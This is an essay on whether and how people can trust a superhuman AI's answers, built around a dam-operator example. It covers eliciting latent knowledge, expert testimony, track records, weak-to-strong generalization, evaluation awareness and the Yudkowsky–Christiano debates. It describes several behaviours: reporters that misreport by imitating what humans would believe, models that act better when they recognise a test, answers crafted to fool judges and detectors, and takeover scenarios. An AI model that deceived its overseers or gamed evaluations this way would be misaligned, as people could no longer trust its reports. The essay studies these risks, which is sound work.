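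Developers could also penalize the reporter according to how much of the predictor's computation it waits for. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out that the robber leaves with the diamond, whereas the human simulator usually has to wait for the footage, which the predictor produces last. Christiano and colleagues respond with a counterexample in which a robber first takes perfect control of the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out. When he takes control, it is already clear that the owner will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether he will steal it. The reporter can reduce its penalty by answering "present" immediately.

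People could also check whether a reporter's answers are consistent across many cases. Suppose 100 plans include an odd pattern of memory access which, unknown to people, helps to take over the camera. The predictor forecasts that the diamond will look safe in about 50 of them, in 49 because the plan takes over the camera and in 1 because the vault really stops the robber. A direct translator reports those numbers. People who don't know what the memory pattern does think the two explanations are equally likely, so a human simulator reports about 25 cases of each and almost none in which the plan takes over the camera and the vault also stops the robber. If the two events were unrelated, they should occur together in about 6 cases. The shortage suggests that the reporter's answers are guesses between rival explanations of the same footage, and training could penalise this.

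But a reporter could learn to pass this check too. It could start with the human simulator's answers, work out which patterns the checkers will look for, and alter the answers to remove them. Most of the computation this takes depends on the size of the human model, so if the predictor is a trillion times larger than that model, cheating could still take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues don't consider this argument conclusive, and they think some consistency check might still make honesty easier.

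### The prize contest

In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for better ideas. According to its *ELK prize results*, it received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000. Proposals could win a prize by overcoming the counterexamples already listed, and the Center then described new counterexamples to the winning approaches.

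One winner, Sam Marks, suggested that a reporter's answers should change only a little when the world changes only a little. For example, a robber might raise a screen with a fake picture in front of the camera, taking one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on. On the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames, and the human simulator's answer jumps from "gone" to "present", although the theft is nearly the same as on the ninth. It is hard to measure how much the world has changed, however, because the reporter has access only to the predictor's internal state. If the predictor stores its knowledge as sentences, a small change to that state, such as adding the word "not", can mean that the diamond is stolen rather than safe.

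Several other winners proposed training a series of reporters for gradually stronger predictors. Translation should be easy for the weakest predictor, and each new reporter would need only a small update. The Alignment Research Center notes that many machine-learning researchers have a similar hope, that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest. Its counterexample is a predictor that switches to a completely different method, such as tracking moving objects in the Game of Life instead of cells. The reporter then needs an entirely new translation, and it may be simpler to add a human simulator for the new part. The reporter could end up truthful about some subjects and not others, and people might not know which.

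These counterexamples show only that a remedy could fail. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works however the predictor reasons, so they reject a method once they can describe one possible predictor that defeats it. They find it plausible that training on easy questions would produce a truthful reporter in practice. Christiano gave about even odds that a method could work in every case.

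For anyone who has to act without such a method, they suggest training many reporters in different ways and rejecting a plan if any of them reports tampering. This is practical for the vault's owner, because she can discard a suspicious plan and try another. It would help the dam operator less. If one reporter in ten wrongly predicts that the dam will fail, acting on that prediction would lose the valley a season of water.

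### Why ordinary questions might be enough

Christiano and colleagues ask a reporter only for truthful answers to questions that people already understand and that have clear answers, such as whether the diamond is there or whether people are safe. They think this may be enough to use powerful AI safely, even if the reporter might never be able to explain the system's reasoning. If AI systems keep people alive and well and leave them room to learn, people can settle harder questions about the future later, when they are wiser. People also wouldn't need a precise boundary for "alive" or "healthy", because if it is unclear whether people are alive, something has already gone wrong.

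The reporter would mainly have to distinguish the normal reason why things look fine from every other reason. If people look happy on camera, the normal reason is that they are happy and the camera works, but they could also be actors, or the camera could be pointing at a film. The reporter wouldn't have to say which other reason applies. The dam operator could ask whether the pressure readings are falling because there is less water in the soil. A truthful "no" would be enough to make her send out a drilling crew, even if she had no word for the real cause.

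This works for many concepts that have no exact match in the system's model. An AI that describes the world as constantly changing fields may have no variable for "the same chair", but it can still tell whether somebody replaced the chair a minute ago. Other human concepts are mistaken. Doctors once blamed infectious disease on bad air, or miasma. If ten guests catch flu at a party, an AI that knows about viruses could reasonably say that there was miasma in the room, because something real caused the pattern that people use the word to explain. If a poisoner made the guests ill, it should say there was no miasma. "Channel" could be a concept of this kind in the dam example.

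Some things that people care about may be missing from the system's model. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that predicts society from principles about how ideas spread, without reference to what individual people want. Similarly, a system that predicts dam failures from age and weather may not represent seepage at all. If the operator asked it about a channel, a truthful reporter would have nothing to translate, but a human simulator would still give her a confident answer.

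The hardest cases concern people's own judgment. Christiano and colleagues describe a man who watches an expertly chosen ten-second advertisement and decides five years later to devote his life to making paperclips. He is healthy and content, and the answers to ordinary questions about him would seem fine. They concede that their kind of reporter would not detect the problem. They suggest comparing many futures that would have looked equally good to him beforehand. If he ends up devoted to paperclips in only one of them, the AI should not treat that choice as a guide to what he really wants. They don't know whether this can work. Whether people are safe is therefore an ordinary question about Friday's flood, but not about how an AI adviser affects the town's opinions over ten years.

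### Will machines have human concepts?

The main reason to expect a system to have counterparts for human concepts is John Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*. As stated in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, it holds that only a small part of the information in most physical systems matters far away from them, that human concepts usually capture that part, and that many different kinds of learning system will arrive at roughly the same concepts. For example, predicting what a gas will do usually requires its temperature, pressure and volume, but not the position of each molecule. Likewise, whether the town below the dam floods depends on how much water arrives and when, so any good predictor of floods should have something like the concept of "flow".

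*Natural Latents* (2025) gives a mathematical condition under which translation must be possible. Suppose two observers make the same predictions about a biased die but may think about it differently, and a long record of its rolls is split in half. The die's bias meets the condition because anyone can estimate it well from either half alone, and anyone who knows it learns nothing more about one half from the other.

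Suppose that once the first observer's quantity is known, neither half gives any further information about the other, and that people can estimate the second observer's quantity from either half. The second quantity is then information that the two halves share. The first quantity accounts for everything they share, so it determines the second. If both quantities have both properties, each determines the other, and the observers can translate between them. If the properties hold approximately, so does this result. Without further assumptions, no weaker condition guarantees translation. *Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the idea to neural networks, where a researcher who finds a pattern of activity with both properties has found the network's version of the bias.

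If "diamond" is a concept of this kind, the direct translator may need only a short dictionary, and a penalty on complexity might work after all. The channel under the dam is a less promising case. Heavy rain can also make springs muddy, and a faulty gauge can also show falling pressure, so neither sign is enough by itself to reveal a channel. The theorem gives no guarantee for concepts that people can't estimate from separate pieces of evidence.

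It is also unclear how far different learners agree. A reader commenting on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* accepted that human concepts are useful but doubted that they are the only useful ones, since rival scientific schools describe the same phenomenon in different ways. The reader was still hopeful, because an AI with enough useful concepts might have ours among them. Later science has kept some older concepts and dropped others. Newton's account of gravity survives as a special case of general relativity, but miasma has no place in modern medicine. *Natural Abstractions* formally proves several results from Wentworth's programme, but also criticises its progress and its relevance to AI alignment.

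### The objection that truth is cheap

Even if the system has a concept of the diamond, training still has to connect the word "diamond" to it. A reporter's dictionary assigns human words to parts of the predictor, and training rewards any dictionary that makes the teacher's answers true. One objection from mathematical logic is that far too many dictionaries do this. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent set of sentences in a standard logical language has an interpretation that makes them all true. A reporter could therefore predict what the teacher will say and then choose meanings that make it true, whatever is happening in the vault.

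Some of these false dictionaries fit only by luck. Suppose the predictor has a million on/off variables that behave like independent coin tosses, and people have recorded on ten nights whether the diamond was there. About a thousand of the variables will match all ten answers by chance. Thirty nights of records would probably eliminate them all. But if the reporter may combine variables, for example by answering "present" when at least two of three chosen variables are on, about 150 million combinations will match all thirty answers. Sixty nights would probably eliminate those too.

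A predictor that models people may well have a variable for what the teacher will believe. More answers from the teacher can't rule that variable out, because it matches all of them, including the mistaken ones. The natural abstraction hypothesis doesn't help either, since people's beliefs could be as natural a concept as diamonds. To find the right variable, researchers probably have to look at how variables work inside the predictor, as experiments on reading models' knowledge try to do. A variable for the diamond should change when the robber picks up the diamond, even if the footage stays the same.

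Even the right dictionary would give people only what the system believes, including any honest errors.

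## The case for relying on a tested record

A record of the system's earlier answers would expose honest errors as well as lies, if people later found out what was true. The dam operator could therefore set aside the unreadable pages and check how often the system has been right about other dams.

People rely on each other in a similar way. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, lists things he believes without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car stalls because the carburettor needs rebuilding. He argues that a layman has good reason to believe a claim if he has good reason to believe that an expert has good reasons for it, even though the layman may be unable to repeat the expert's inquiry, assess its results or understand them. If such beliefs were irrational, people would become less rational as their society learned more. Hardwig thinks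 that a layman who insists on working everything out for himself will end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than one who defers.

Hardwig holds that sustained and systematic inquiry makes someone an expert, whether or not she turns out to be right. The dam operator can't easily apply this test, because she can't tell whether the system's pages record an inquiry or only resemble one. Hardwig also admits that a layman's questions will expose only the more obvious frauds.

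### Choosing between two experts

Suppose a second AI system tells the operator that the dam is sound. Goldman (2001) asks in *Experts* how a novice can choose between rival experts without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, appraisals of their competence (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

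The operator can't judge the arguments directly, but she may notice that one system answers every objection while the other leaves several unanswered. Goldman treats this as an uncertain sign of expertise, since well-coached witnesses also give smooth answers. The sign is even less reliable when developers have trained a system to win a judge's approval. Appraising an expert requires examiners who know the field, and no human would know enough to appraise a superintelligence.

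Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The operator might learn that an irrigation company paid for the second system, but she would find it much harder to discover an aim that a system had acquired in training.

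Other systems might also agree with the first. Suppose the operator puts the chance of failure at 1 in 100, and the first system warns about 90 percent of dams that would fail and 10 percent of dams that would hold. A warning is nine times as likely if her dam will fail as if it will hold, so it raises the odds of failure from 1:99 to 9:99, or about 8 percent. If a second system is equally accurate and makes its mistakes independently, its agreement raises the odds to 81:99, or 45 percent. But if the second system copies the first, its agreement adds nothing. Goldman proves that a partial follower's agreement also adds nothing if the follower is as likely to follow the first expert into a mistake as into a truth. AI systems that learned from the same texts may share many mistakes, so agreement among ten of them could provide little more evidence than one system's answer.

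Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. He argues that a novice can sometimes check an expert's past answers, because a question that is beyond her at one time can be easy later. Few people today could work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. Someone who keeps answering such questions correctly in advance must have some method, and a novice can know this without knowing what the method is. Likewise, the operator can see that another dam has collapsed without knowing soil mechanics.

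### Trusting a calculation nobody can follow

Scientists already rely on computer simulations with too many steps for anyone to check. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, call a process *epistemically opaque* to a person who can't access and survey all the steps that justify its result. They argue that scientists may still believe the result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their view, *computational reliabilism*, adapts an older theory of Goldman's. He illustrated that theory with an espresso machine. After one good cup, another is likely only if the machine is reliable.

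Under Goldman's theory, a person can be justified in using a reliable process without being able to show that it is reliable. Durán and Formanek want scientists to have reasons to believe the process is reliable, and they describe four sources of such reasons. First, scientists can verify that the program solves its equations correctly and validate its results against measurements. Second, they can test whether models with different structures give the same result. Third, they can look at the history of successes and failures. Fourth, they can draw on expert knowledge, which Durán and Formanek consider weak by itself. Each source needs its own support, and Durán and Formanek admit they can't say where this chain ends.

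A flood simulation for the valley could do well on all four. Engineers know which equations it should solve, and they can compare its results with past floods. The AI system's warning has less support. Experts can't follow the system's reasoning, and if it learned its method from data, there may be no equations to verify. Agreement between different systems helps only if they make different mistakes. Durán has since extended computational reliabilism from simulations to a broader range of algorithms. For a system like this one, though, most of the support has to come from comparing its answers with what happened.

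### What a thousand correct answers show

Suppose people have checked 1,000 of the system's claims and found no errors. If the system is wrong about a fraction p of such claims, and its errors are independent, the chance of a clean record is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. This chance is just under 5 percent when p is 0.3 percent, and lower when p is higher. The record therefore puts the error rate below about 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence. It doesn't show that the system never errs, because a system with an error rate of 0.1 percent would still have a 37 percent chance of a clean record.

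For other clean records of a reasonable length, dividing 3 by the number of checks gives nearly the same bound as the exact formula:

| Claims checked, with no errors | Error rate below, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

The bound covers only claims drawn in the same way as the ones people checked. If 990 of the 1,000 were forecasts of the next day's water pressure and only ten were warnings that a dam would fail, the operator who has received a warning must rely on those ten, and her bound is 26 percent. If all 1,000 claims concerned the same 20 dams, and the system tends to be right or wrong about a dam as a whole, the record provides little more evidence than 20 checks would.

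A low overall error rate can also hide a poor record on warnings, because failures are rare. Suppose the system assesses 10,000 dams, one of which will fail this year, and wrongly condemns 0.3 percent of the sound ones. About 99.7 percent of its assessments will be correct, but it will issue about 30 false warnings and at most one true one.

### From questions people can check to questions they can't

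People can't have a record of how often a system is right about questions they can't check. As a substitute, researchers can study cases where a weaker model trains a stronger one on questions that the weaker model often gets wrong but whose answers the researchers know.

Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They first trained a small model on correct answers and used it to label new questions. They then trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included. For comparison, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do with perfect supervision. They measured success by the share of the gap between the small model and this ceiling that the large model had closed:

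share of gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60 percent, the student scores 72 percent and the ceiling is 80 percent, the student has recovered 60 percent of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only imitated its supervisor would recover none of it.

*Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues at OpenAI, tested large models trained under the supervision of smaller ones. On standard language tasks, the large models often did much better than their supervisors. Burns and colleagues improved these results by also rewarding the large model for confidence in its own answers, even where it disagreed with its supervisor. With this method, a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 could bring GPT-4 close to the performance of GPT-3.5. On chess puzzles, the large models did reasonably well when they were close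 in size to their supervisors, but larger ones recovered less of the gap between their supervisors' performance and their own full ability. The large models did poorly at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer. The study concluded that ordinary human supervision would still not be enough to align superhuman models.

The setup may also have made success too easy. The large model was trained on a great deal of human writing, which may have included the right answers. Human writing couldn't give a superintelligence the answers to questions that no human has solved.

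Later work found that the method can fail when the supervisor labels data unlike the data it was trained on. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, trained a weak image classifier on ordinary photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19, the strong model ended up less accurate than its weak supervisor. The researchers got better results by using several weak models and letting the strong model learn how much weight to give each. The strong model started with the pictures on which all the weak models agreed, and it usually came to rely most on the most accurate of them without being told which one that was. This method beat the best alternative by 55 percent on image classification and 33 percent on learning human preferences. *Trust Functions* (2026) proposes a related remedy that uses the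 strong model's internal activity to decide which weak labels to trust.

*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason for caution. If the model's original training data and the supervisor's labels are both biased, mixing them generally doesn't remove the bias, however much data there is.

Other researchers train a model on easy questions, with correct answers, and test it on hard ones. In 2024 Peter Hase and colleagues reported that this worked almost as well as training on the hard questions. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They took results from more than 4,000 language models on each of six benchmarks and used a formula from educational testing to estimate how hard each question was for models. The formula gives a model a 50 percent chance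 of answering correctly when the question's difficulty equals the model's ability, with better odds on easier questions and worse odds on harder ones. The researchers then sorted each benchmark's questions into ten levels of difficulty, trained seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the others.

Training on questions of one difficulty level mostly helped models with questions at neighbouring levels. On a benchmark of university-style questions, models trained on the easiest tenth did well on other easy questions, but their performance fell quickly from the middle of the scale upwards. When the gap in difficulty between training and test questions was large, training sometimes made a model worse. Kordi and colleagues also found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones models get wrong. This could help the reliabilist, since a question that no human can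 check may be easy for the system. But it also means that engineers can't use their own sense of difficulty to judge whether a new question resembles those in the record.

The method of training seems to matter. Kordi and colleagues trained their models to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) tested several methods on problems about graphs (networks of points and links). Training on small graphs improved performance on larger ones under every method except plain imitation of answers, and reinforcement learning worked best. Accuracy still fell as the graphs grew. Skills transferred less easily to the same kind of problem in a different form, such as ordinary language instead of code, than to larger problems.

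These experiments give the operator some reason to trust the system on a harder case of a familiar kind, such as seepage under a taller dam, but less reason to trust it on a kind of failure that nobody has recorded. They also test whether models can learn the correct answers, but not whether the answers they give match what they have learned.

### When a good record misleads

The program KataGo plays the board game Go better than any human, a reputation it earned over a great many games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to find its weaknesses. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, although it didn't play Go well by ordinary standards. It got KataGo to build a ring of stones, then surrounded and captured the ring, and KataGo didn't respond to the danger until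 it was too late. Human experts learned the method and beat KataGo with it unaided.

In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three ways of defending Go programs, including training them against attacks. Some defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat all three defences.

KataGo's record was genuine, but its usual opponents hadn't steered the game into such positions, and a thousand more ordinary games would probably not have exposed the flaw. The dam system could have a similar weakness, which might show up after an unusual run of floods or if somebody tampered with the gauges.

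A system can also behave differently when it recognises a test. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, and OpenAI reported on training two models to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent in OpenAI's o3, and from 8.7 to 0.3 percent in the smaller o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often included references to possibly being under evaluation. Covert actions became less common when the researchers altered that reasoning to show awareness of a test, and more common when they altered it to show unawareness. They could not rule out that recognising the tests accounted for part of the improvement, so the rates in ordinary use may be higher than those measured.

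Models can recognise tests fairly well. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more test-like about 83 percent of the time; the human baseline was 92 percent. In February 2026 Anthropic reported that Apollo had found no egregious misbehaviour in preliminary tests of Claude Opus 4.6. But the model remarked so often on being tested that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

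### Audits, delayed checks and disguised tests

A reliabilist can answer that these cases call for better records, for example from random audits. The system commits to all its claims before people choose some at random and check them by whatever means it takes, such as draining a reservoir and digging. If the sampled claims prove true, that also supports the unchecked ones, including those too expensive to check routinely. Random selection also prevents the system from choosing which claims people test. If 1 percent of the claims are false, an audit of 300 has a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false claim.

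Random audits are much worse at catching rare deception. If a system makes 10,000 claims and lies in one, an audit of 1,000 has a one in ten chance of catching it. Audits also can't protect against a change in conditions like the one that defeated KataGo, so testers have to search for failures as well as sample ordinary cases.

Delayed checks, like Goldman's eclipse, suit forecasts whose outcomes everyone will eventually see, but they are harder to use for warnings that people act on. If the operator lowers the reservoir and the dam stands, she still won't know whether it would have failed. A crew could excavate the foundation but might not recognise the damage. Developers also replace their models often, so slow checks may mostly build up a record for a system that nobody uses any more. Goldman argues that people trained by a proven expert probably share some of her expertise. Users might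 similarly extend some of their trust in an old version to a new one, though developers would still have to test whatever they had changed.

The third remedy is a test that the system can't distinguish from real use. Engineers could mix live readings with readings from old dams whose foundations crews had already dug up. If the system couldn't tell them apart, it would have no way to behave better on the old dams than on the new ones. This may be practical for a system that receives only gauge readings. It gets harder as systems learn more about the world, since a superintelligence might recognise an old dam from the pattern of its floods.

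With all three remedies, the operator could have a record worth acting on, depending on how harmful a mistake would be. She would want about 300 randomly audited warnings from dams like hers, all correct, before concluding that fewer than 1 percent of such warnings are false. Few dams are close to failure in any one year, so collecting that many could take a very long time.

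## The case that none of these is enough

A dam operator who needs 300 audited warnings before she trusts the next one may lose her dam while she collects them. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks humanity is in a worse position, because its first serious mistake with a superintelligence could kill everyone. He gave his reasons in "AGI Ruin" (2022), an essay on the website of MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

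He thinks safety is possible in principle, and that people could probably build a safe superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that had turned out to work. But they don't have one, and he doubts they will find the methods before they need them.

### Plans that nobody can check

A system that is smarter than people in some field considers options they would never think of, so they can't review everything it examined. Its plans take effect in a world that nobody fully understands, so people can't tell by inspecting a plan whether its consequences will be good. Yudkowsky adds that people consult such a system because it knows something they don't, even if only that a certain series of actions leads to the result they want. Without that knowledge, they can't work out everything else the actions will do. If they could,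 he argues, the system would be much weaker than humans in that field.

He compares this to showing the design of an air conditioner to someone from the thirteenth century. The person could study every part and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physics that nobody knew then.

The advice to lower the reservoir is a mild case, since engineers know most of what happens when they open a gate. Suppose the system instead designed a new compound to inject into the foundation and seal the channel. The engineers could test how strong it is and whether it poisons fish, but they wouldn't know to test whether it reacts slowly with the clay in a way no chemist has seen.

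Yudkowsky concludes that people can't check any output powerful enough to save the world. He has in mind a *pivotal act*, an action that prevents everyone else from building an unsafe superintelligence. His example is destroying all the world's GPUs, the chips developers use to train AI systems. He doesn't recommend this, but he thinks a pivotal act would need almost as much power. He knows of no act weak enough to be safe that would still work.

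He also objects to translation and tested records. He expects an AI system's thoughts to be so alien that few of them would translate into human terms, even if researchers could see everything inside it. A system that understands its situation can also choose what people observe, including how capable it seems, so a good record might show only what the system wanted people to see. Some dangerous behaviour might not appear in any early test, because a system has no real opportunity to overpower its makers until it is capable of doing so.

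In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *IABIED Book Review* quotes its thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like present techniques and understanding, everyone on Earth will die. The book's online *Resources for Chapter 11* lists among the chapter's questions whether people could simply direct AI to solve the safety problem for them. The thesis implies that they could not, at least with present methods.

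The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* points out a premise that the book barely argues for, which is that nobody can soon build a system that is superintelligent at answering questions honestly without giving it long-term goals of its own. The dam operator only wants an honest answer, so she needs this premise to be false. Lawfare also considers the book's thesis unproven, partly because the book doesn't settle how hard it is to align an AI system or what will happen before the first superhuman one exists.

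Paul Christiano answered the 2022 essay in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and permanently taking control from humanity, and that people must get safety right on the first critical try. But he thinks they can learn a great deal from experiments before then. He also rejects the search for a single pivotal act, because he thinks AI systems could reduce the danger through many smaller contributions, such as advancing safety research and demonstrating risks convincingly. People might be able to check each of these, even if they couldn't check a plan to destroy every GPU. On whether AI minds will be alien, he thinks it plausible that systems will learn much of how to think by predicting humans.

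*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* traces several of these disputes to the speed of progress. Christiano expects gradual improvement, with people widely using each advance before the next arrives, while Yudkowsky expects sudden jumps. If progress is gradual, people can use a system they have already tested to help check a slightly better one. After a large jump, they may have no tested system good enough to help check the new one.

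### Whether checking is easier than finding

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, John Wentworth disputes Christiano's starting point, that checking an answer is generally easier than finding one. He argues that people have drawn the wrong lesson from P and NP. A problem is in NP only if its answers are easy to check, so the theory suggests that checking is easier than finding only among problems where checking is easy.

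He gives the example of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. Anyone can write one. But no method can tell, for every program that somebody else might supply, whether it halts. One reader suggested a more practical example. It is easy to multiply two large prime numbers, but very hard to tell from the product alone that it has exactly two prime factors. (It becomes easy again if the sender includes the two primes as a certificate.)

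Christiano replied with an example about piles of sand. Someone who has to make a pile more than 6 inches tall can make one of 12 inches. Someone who has to judge a pile of 6.0000001 inches needs very precise instruments and a philosophical account of what "tall" means, but she can ask for a taller pile instead. Likewise, if she asks for a program that halts and can't tell whether the one she gets will halt, she can reject it.

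Wentworth answered that borderline cases are only part of the difficulty. A checker has to be right about every input, and an adversary will look for one that seems clearly fine and isn't. The checker won't send that input back, because she will see nothing wrong with it. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) proves a formal version of the point that a checker must be right about every input. A reduction is a program that turns each case of one problem into a case of another with the same answer. To confirm that a proposed reduction is correct, a checker must rule out failure on every input of a given length, which adds a layer of difficulty beyond that of the two problems themselves.

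Wentworth also thinks everyday checking looks easy because people tolerate mistakes. He expects that almost nobody would feel competent to review a scientific paper if they faced a death sentence for missing a problem in it. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers under that threat either. He thinks a meaningful chance of catching fraud is enough for delegating work to AI. That may be true in training, where developers can penalise each fraud they catch over thousands of tasks. But a meaningful chance wouldn't be enough for the dam operator if a single missed fraud could flood the town.

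The two agree that it is harder to check that somebody else's software is secure than to write secure software. Christiano's explanation is that an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to look everywhere. But people can usually confirm a flaw quickly once somebody points it out, so AI systems could do the searching. He asked for examples of flaws that people can't confirm even after being shown where they are. He had looked at results from a contest to hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them.

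Wentworth thought this was weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice such examples even if they were common. He gave the example of juries, which he considers unreliable even after one lawyer has explained what is wrong with the other's case. Christiano answered that people can settle disputes about whether software is vulnerable by carrying out the attack. He added that they can also look for flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm, and see whether the ones that are hard to confirm are common.

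A reader objected that confirming flaws one at a time never shows that none are left, and Christiano's reply doesn't solve this problem. If an AI critic finds nothing wrong with the dam system's plan, the operator has a reason for confidence only if she knows how often the critic misses flaws. To know that, she would need a record of how the critic performed in tests.

### Not knowing what to look for

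Wentworth's second argument is that, even without an adversary, people who don't know a field often don't know which flaws to look for. He believes most things in his house are worse than they could be in ways he didn't notice when he bought them. For example, someone whose screen is at a bad angle may get a sore neck only hours later and take a while to work out the cause. Manufacturers have little reason to fix faults that don't affect sales. Wentworth expects the same problem if people delegate safety research to AI without knowing what good research would look like.

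Results may not reveal the fault either. Suppose 100 workers each make one part of an expensive product, and the product fails. A worker may be unable to tell whether his part caused the failure. Similarly, if the dam slumped while the operator was lowering the reservoir, she might never learn whether the system's advice was wrong or a gate had opened too far.

Wentworth argues that most real problems aren't in NP. For example, he wouldn't know how to write down the conditions that make a refrigerator the best one for him, let alone check them. Another reader objected that complexity theory is about precisely stated computations, and nobody has stated the choice of a refrigerator as one. If that is right, the theory doesn't help either side much with such questions.

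Wentworth summarised Christiano as believing that checking is generally easy. One reader objected that Christiano claims only that checking is easier than finding a solution. On that reading, a hidden fault in a refrigerator counts against the claim only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing the fault.

Wentworth replied that a single property is enough to block delegation in AI safety if people's survival depends on it and they can't easily check it. The comparison Christiano defends doesn't answer this, because checking can be easier than finding and still be too hard. But Wentworth's argument shows only that such a property would be a serious problem. He still needs to show that people can't avoid depending on one.

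### Searching for an answer that the judge will accept

A system that searches through enough answers can find one that fools even a good judge. Suppose only one in 1,000 of the answers it might give is wrong but would convince her. If the system considers 10,000 answers, it will come across ten of these on average, and the chance that it comes across none is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005 percent.

The system might still give the judge a sound answer. If one candidate in 100 is sound and the judge accepts all of those, the search finds about 100 sound answers along with about 10 wrong ones that she also accepts. A system that picked at random from these would be wrong about one time in 11. On a harder question, only one candidate in 100,000 might be sound, and the wrong answers she accepts would outnumber the sound ones by 100 to 1. A system that picks the most acceptable answer may do even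 worse, because a wrong answer can be shaped entirely to suit the judge without having to fit the facts.

This argument assumes that the system chooses answers by how likely the judge is to accept them. It needn't intend to deceive anyone, since training that rewards approval can produce the same result, as it did in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. A system that looked only for the truth would sometimes mislead the judge by mistake, but searching longer wouldn't make it better at finding her weaknesses.

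The calculation also assumes the candidates are independent. If all 10,000 are variations on 20 ideas, and either every version of an idea fools the judge or none does, the chance of finding one that fools her falls to about 2 percent. But in the MIRI essay, Yudkowsky notes that human raters make regular, predictable errors. A superintelligence that had learned these errors could go straight to the answers that exploit them instead of searching at random.

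A better judge helps only until the search covers more candidates. If one candidate in a million would fool her, a search of 10,000 has about a 1 percent chance of finding one, but a search of ten million has a 99.995 percent chance. Tools for reading a system's thoughts have a similar weakness. Yudkowsky argues that training a system until a detector finds no bad thoughts partly removes them and partly makes them harder to detect.

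Christiano agrees that people probably wouldn't want an arbitrarily smart AI to pursue any fixed reward as hard as possible. He is most hopeful about rewards that become smarter along with the system. In one version, the part of the model that makes plans and the part that evaluates them learn from the same data, so the evaluator has the same evidence as the planner. He still worries that the planner may know something that the evaluator doesn't use, as in the case of the diamond and the camera.

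### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some sceptics go further and argue that mathematics rules out verifying an advanced AI. Their arguments build on a result that Alan Turing proved in 1936. As Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* explains, no general procedure can decide whether any given computer program will eventually halt. Suppose a checker could do this for every program. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on itself and does the opposite of what the checker predicts, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

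In 1953 Henry Rice extended this to almost any question about what programs do. For example, suppose a checker could tell, for every gate-control program, whether it would ever open all the gates at once. An engineer could take any ordinary program X and write a controller that first runs X and then, if X halts, opens all the gates. The checker's answer would reveal whether X halts, and no checker can determine that for every X.

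Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove a version of Rice's theorem for tools that analyse and verify software. They also show that when there are infinitely many possible claims about a program, finding true ones is harder than checking given ones. This supports Christiano's comparison in a setting where even checking has no perfect general method.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* that the problem remains even though real computers have finite memory. He is replying to Melo and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that developers could make alignment decidable by restricting AI systems to designs that always halt. His reply relies on a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. A logician can write a sentence that describes a machine's run as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each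 memory cell. The sentence includes the machine's rules and requires the machine to stop eventually, so some finite grid fits it exactly when the machine halts. Because no procedure can tell for every machine whether it halts, none can tell for every sentence whether some finite structure fits it. No procedure can therefore decide, for every safety rule, whether the rule holds on all possible finite hardware.

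Gumbau Mezquita accepts that people could in principle check one fixed, finite system by going through all its states, but this may take far too long. Chess, for example, has about 10⁴⁴ positions. He concludes that no method of verification can be *sound* (it never passes an unsafe system), *complete* (it passes every safe one) and *tractable* (it finishes in a reasonable time) at once.

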